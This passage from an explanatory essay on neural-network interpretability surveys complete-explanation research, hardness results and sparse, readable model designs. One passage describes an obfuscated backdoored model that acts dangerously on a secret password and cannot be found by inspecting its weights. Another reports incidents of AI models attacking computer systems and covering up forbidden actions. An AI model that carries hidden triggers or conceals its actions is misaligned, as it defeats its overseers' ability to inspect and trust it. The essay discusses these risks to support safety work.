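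The first explanation that anyone finds can be more than 200 times as long as it needs to be, as a recent proof in mathematics illustrates. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had released a proof that month of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. It was 17 million lines long in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) confirms a version of only 76,000 lines, which appeared five days after the first.

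The analogy is limited. Both versions prove the same statement, whereas a shorter account of a network may be less accurate. A network also stores arbitrary facts, which no rewriting can shorten much. The proof supports the first bet, but its history counts against the second, because mathematicians had strong numerical evidence for the hypothesis long before it was proved, 167 years after Riemann proposed it.

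Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. These include finding explanations automatically, applying the methods to real-world data, and answering questions that sampling cannot. If the programme is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that this will become clear within 6 to 12 months.

### What the hardness results cover

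Several results from theoretical computer science seem to rule out a general method for explaining networks. Most of them concern the network that is hardest to explain, which may be very different from one that ordinary training produces.

One problem is finding a network's smallest circuit, the smallest part that reproduces its output on every input. A ReLU network can compute any logical formula. If no input makes the formula true, the network always outputs 0, and an empty circuit is enough to reproduce it. A method that always found the smallest circuit would therefore reveal whether any given formula can be true. This is the satisfiability problem, which most computer scientists believe no efficient method solves in every case. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved in 2024 that many versions of circuit discovery are intractable, some even when an approximate answer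 is enough.

These theorems mean that the methods researchers use to find circuits can't come with a general guarantee of having found the best one. They don't show that circuits are hard to find in trained networks, and researchers rarely need the smallest circuit or one that works on every input. Arora and colleagues, for example, needed only about 200 neurons to account for Llama's choice of verb.

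Cryptography poses a more serious problem. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but hides how it works. Dunbar and Aaronson note that arbitrary AI models can be obfuscated in the worst case. Suppose one model is always harmless, and another does something dangerous when it receives a secret 256-bit password. Under common cryptographic assumptions, an obfuscator can make the two impossible to tell apart efficiently, even for someone who can inspect every weight. Testing random inputs wouldn't help either, because each guess has a 1 in 2^256 chance of matching the password.

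The obfuscated model can still be explained by the original program and a record of how the obfuscator changed it. An algorithm could check this explanation by repeating the changes. Obfuscation is therefore compatible with Christiano's first bet, but it shows that nobody can always find the explanation from the finished weights alone. This is one reason ARC wants to build explanations during training. Wu and colleagues likewise expect that explaining a network chosen by an adversary would require access to the process that selected it.

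This is a practical concern if someone sabotages a model and hides the records. But the theorems don't show that ordinary training produces obfuscated networks. Gradient descent has trouble finding even a hidden parity without partial signals, so it seems unlikely to produce a cryptographic construction by accident. Obfuscation is harder to rule out in a network trained on many intermediate results, since Daniely showed that such training can teach a network functions it couldn't otherwise learn.

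Algorithmic information theory sets a different kind of limit. It measures the complexity of a string of bits by the length of the shortest program that prints it. Fewer than 2^(n−20) programs are shorter than n − 20 bits, so fewer than one in a million n-bit strings have a program that short. Nearly all strings are therefore almost incompressible.

This result applies to typical random strings, and the weights of a trained network are not typical. The training code, data and random seed specify them exactly, however large the network is. That description may be much shorter than the weights, but it is almost no help in understanding how the network works, so the shortest description of a network can be a poor explanation. The matching sampling principle also avoids the limit, because it allows the explanation to be as long as the parameters.

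Another theorem in the same field is that no algorithm can find the shortest program for every string. This too is about all strings, so it doesn't prevent researchers from finding a good explanation of a particular network, though they may never know whether a much shorter one exists.

### Teams that settled for partial understanding

While ARC pursues complete explanations, two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from that goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had given up "ambitious reverse-engineering" as its main focus. The team now chooses problems that suit its skills and bear directly on making advanced AI go well, and it measures progress by experiment.

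Anthropic changed its priorities in a similar way in December 2026. Lindsey says recent models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so methods that rely only on their text are becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. The team has also spent more time investigating incidents in which Claude and other models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which researchers may be able to find out without explaining the rest of the network.

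Both teams were choosing what to work on, and a method that catches some misbehaviour now may be more valuable than a full explanation that arrives too late. But their decisions suggest that researchers with years of experience in reverse engineering no longer expect it to be the quickest way to make AI safer.

ARC shares Hendrycks and Hiscott's concern that short explanations omit rare cases, but concludes that explanations should be longer and that an algorithm should read them.

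Christiano accepts that partial methods are important, but worries that developers may be unable to fix the problems these methods detect. If interpretability shows that a model is misaligned, adjusting its training or strengthening controls may not work if the model is sufficiently capable. A complete explanation could help developers predict how the model will behave in new situations and train it against that prediction. Christiano estimates a 20 to 30% chance that existing methods will fail before AI is broadly superhuman, and sees ARC's work mainly as a backup for that case.

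## Attempts to build capable networks from readable parts

If capable networks have to be opaque, networks built to be readable should fall further behind as tasks get harder. A constant gap would mean that readability reduces performance but doesn't prevent a network from handling hard tasks. Chain of thought gives a system some readable steps without changing what happens inside each forward pass, whereas the attempts below change the network itself or replace it with something simpler.

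### Many models with the same accuracy

There is a general argument that accurate, readable models should exist. According to *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), many standard algorithms perform about equally well on a vast number of datasets. The models that do nearly as well as the best one are called the "Rashomon set". Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that when this set is large, it often contains a model simple enough to read, though finding it may be hard.

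*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives a geometric argument that simple models can be accurate. Suppose every complicated model has a simple one within a distance δ. If four non-overlapping balls of radius δ fit inside the Rashomon set (the set of models nearly as accurate as the best), each ball contains a simple model, so the set contains at least four. But this assumes that every complicated model has a simple one nearby, and rejecting that assumption is much of the pessimistic argument.

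The best evidence comes from tabular data, where each column already represents something people understand, such as age or income. One of Rudin's examples is a set of rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. They are about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use and that can draw on more than a hundred pieces of information.

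Rudin attributes large Rashomon sets to uncertainty in the data. Nobody can predict arrests very well, so a complicated model is only slightly more accurate than a simple one. A mathematical proof is either valid or not, so a rough rule is much less likely to do as well as a complicated one.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends running several different kinds of algorithm as a quick check of whether they perform similarly. They don't on images and text. Convolutional networks clearly beat fully connected ones even on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and no decision tree generates text as well as a transformer. Rudin's argument therefore gives little reason to expect a simple substitute for a language model. It may still apply to the choice between large networks, since two equally accurate ones can differ in how readable they are.

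### Shallow students and small patches

In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2013), Ba and Caruana tested whether shallow networks could replace deep ones. They trained a "student" with one hidden layer to reproduce the scores that a deep "teacher" gave each possible answer. On a speech benchmark, a student with 8,000 hidden units got 21.6% of speech sounds wrong. The same network got 23.1% wrong when trained on the original labels, and a network of similar size with three hidden layers got 21.9% wrong. The teacher, a group of deep convolutional networks, did best, with 18.5% wrong.

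A small shallow network could therefore match the three-layer one, but ordinary training didn't produce one that did. The teacher helped because its scores show how plausible each wrong answer is, and because it can label any amount of new data. Ba and Caruana call the procedure awkward because it needs a very accurate teacher, a large unlabelled dataset or both.

The result did not carry over to stronger image classifiers. *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (2016) repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with better teachers and gave students about as many parameters as the teachers. Students needed several convolutional layers to approach their teachers' accuracy, though fewer than their teachers had. This is what the depth claim predicts, but it has little bearing on opacity. Even to understand a shallow student, which has no composed features, a person would have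 to make sense of 8,000 units acting at once.

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, limited composition in a different way. Their BagNets score small patches of an image for evidence of each class, then combine the scores without using the patches' positions. They tested the models on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, each about 2% of a standard image, the model's top five guesses included the correct class 87.6% of the time. A model using patches of 17 × 17 pixels matched AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning popular.

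BagNets showed that much of the accuracy on ImageNet doesn't require combining distant parts of an object. They score each patch of an image separately, so a person can see exactly how much each one contributed. But a deep network does the scoring, and why it detects a dog's nose in a particular patch remains hidden. BagNets were also less accurate than ResNet-50, the ordinary network they were based on, which gets about 93% when allowed five guesses. By 2022, the best classifiers were right more than 90% of the time on their first guess. Those models were much larger and trained on far more data, so the growing gap doesn't cleanly measure how much accuracy is lost by relying on patches.

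### Nine connections that close a string

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers test opacity more directly, because they keep their depth and lose most of their connections instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept every weight at first and gradually lowered the number, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained. They also set all but the largest quarter of the activations to zero at various points in the network.

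Each neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few of the numbers in the residual stream. This makes it harder for the model to spread one concept over many of those numbers, as dense networks often do.

To measure legibility, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or part of the model, that could still reach a loss of 0.15 with everything else frozen at its average activation. That loss corresponds to giving the right answer a typical probability of 86%. They measured each circuit's size by counting the nonzero weights within it. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

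One of the tasks is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The first layer turns the opening mark into two signals. One is active for any quotation mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit has nine connections and does the task almost perfectly.

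Another task is to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside another list. The same number of brackets gives a lower average in a longer text. If each open bracket counts as 1, two brackets in ten tokens give 0.2, but two in forty give only 0.05, less than one bracket in ten gives. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to fail on long nested lists, and it did, as did dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence for the explanation, because they used it to predict a mistake that nobody had been looking for.

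The third circuit the researchers studied tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it, and a later head uses the name to find that place and fetch the type. The researchers could explain this circuit only in part.

People can read the composed features in these circuits, but Gao and colleagues chose the three tasks because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The parts of the quotation-mark circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, so someone might have found it without knowing the task. The parts of the bracket circuit have 283, plus 1,217 for components left out of the simplified account. The researchers think that circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task.

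### The price of sparse weights

For a model of fixed size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gave smaller circuits and better predictions. This suggests that the trade-off between capability and legibility weakens with scale, whereas the pessimistic argument predicts that it gets stronger.

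Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists this as a problem. Training for longer made the models better at predicting code but generally made their circuits larger. One would expect this if capability itself made networks harder to read, but the effect may be specific to this method.

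Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics chips are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on such blocks, but only about 60 trillion with the circuits that can handle scattered weights. Training is also inefficient because many neurons stop being active. Gao and colleagues conclude that weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. The obstacles they describe come mostly from hardware and training methods, and would exist even if every feature in a frontier model were easy to understand.

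### Small circuits that the model doesn't use

A small circuit can also be misleading. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. Drori then searched for a circuit that does a nonsense task, following male names with "is" and female names with "when", and found one with about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about ten nodes. Since the search can find a circuit for a task the model never learned, the circuits it finds for real tasks may also show mechanisms the model doesn't use.

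In another test, the model had to complete sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". If the two people always have different genders, a circuit can choose the pronoun that matches the first name's gender or the one opposite to the second's. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it must have been using the first name. Many of the circuits Drori extracted got almost all of these same-gender sentences wrong.

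Drori attributes the problem to the search for circuits rather than to sparse training. The problem may also be worse in Drori's experiments than in OpenAI's, because Drori set the unused parts to zero instead of to their averages, which gave smaller circuits. Gao and colleagues did check that removing a circuit from the full model ruins its performance on the task. Still, the sixteenfold difference could change under a stricter test.

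In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study one weight at a time. They remove a weight, and an AI model writes a short rule for the passages where this changes the predictions most. The rule passes if restoring the weight only where the rule applies repairs at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else repairs no more than 25%. On text the AI had not seen, rules reliably passed for 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6% in Drori's sparse story model, compared with 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture as Drori's. Sparse training made weights much easier to describe, but most still had no reliable short rule. The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it does.

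### The same computation in two forms

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. Its model writes children's stories and has five feedforward layers of 8,192 neurons each, but only eight neurons per layer can be active for any token. An AI model described 100 randomly chosen neurons, then used the descriptions to judge which passages would activate them. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons from a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer to match the dense model's loss.

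They also trained a dense layer to imitate the sparse one. Each neuron in the dense copy mixed about 150 of the readable neurons. The two layers do nearly the same computation, but the sparse one is far easier to read. In this case the opacity came from superposition, not from the features themselves. This also supports a modest version of Rudin's argument, in which some equally accurate models are much more readable than others, though none is simple.

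Other methods work on much larger models by changing only part of them. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposed getting around the inefficiency of sparse training by extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models or finding more efficient ways to train for legibility. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) further train a finished model to use as few attention connections as possible. A model with 7 billion parameters kept only 0.44% of its attention connections. Its loss rose from 2.24 to 2.29, lowering the typical probability of the correct token from 10.6% to about 10.2%. Circuits for particular tasks had up to 100 times fewer connections. But the method leaves the feedforward layers, which contain most of the neurons, as dense as before.

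The largest model in this group is Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, put a concept layer between an ordinary transformer and its output. The layer rewrites the transformer's final vector as

named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder,

so anyone can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed to a word. The names come from a library of over 33,000 concepts that the company built by having AI label its training text. Steerling averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six other models of similar size range from 48.2% to 67.3%. Those models used between 2 and 16 times as much computation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cost of the concept layer.

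Madsen and colleagues measured the effect of the concept layer separately by training smaller models with and without it, across a thousandfold range of computation. They found a small penalty that did not grow with scale. The concept layer makes up 89% of the parameters in a network with 10 million parameters, but only 4% in Steerling.

This is the clearest measurement of whether the handicap grows, but it covers only the last step. The transformer below the concept layer is still dense, so the layer can show that a concept influenced a word but not how the network detected the concept. Some concepts also have no names. The evidence is more about whether a capable model's conclusions can be put into readable terms than about whether its composed features can be.

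### What a failure would show

If readable networks fail to catch up because they cost a hundred times as much to run, companies won't build them, though better chips or training methods could change that. The gap would exist for easy tasks such as closing quotation marks as much as for hard ones such as proving theorems.

If the limit is one of principle, the extra size or computation a readable network needs to match an opaque one's capability should keep growing as tasks get harder, under many different methods. Nobody has run that comparison. OpenAI's tasks take a programmer a second or two, and Korznikov and colleagues' model writes for small children. Steerling's benchmarks include harder questions, but it solves only 8% of the problems on the more difficult of its two mathematics tests, and most of its network isn't readable.

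Researchers would also have to separate the effect of task difficulty from the effect of how much a model has learned. A network that has learned more about Python uses each neuron for more things, so even the circuit for closing a string might become harder to isolate. Measuring the circuit for the same easy task in increasingly capable models would show how much of the growth in circuits comes from this sharing of neurons. If circuits for hard tasks grew much faster, that would be better evidence that the tasks themselves require opaque features.

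Gao and colleagues write that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Even under optimistic assumptions, they expect circuits for complex behaviour to be so large that people will need AI to understand them.
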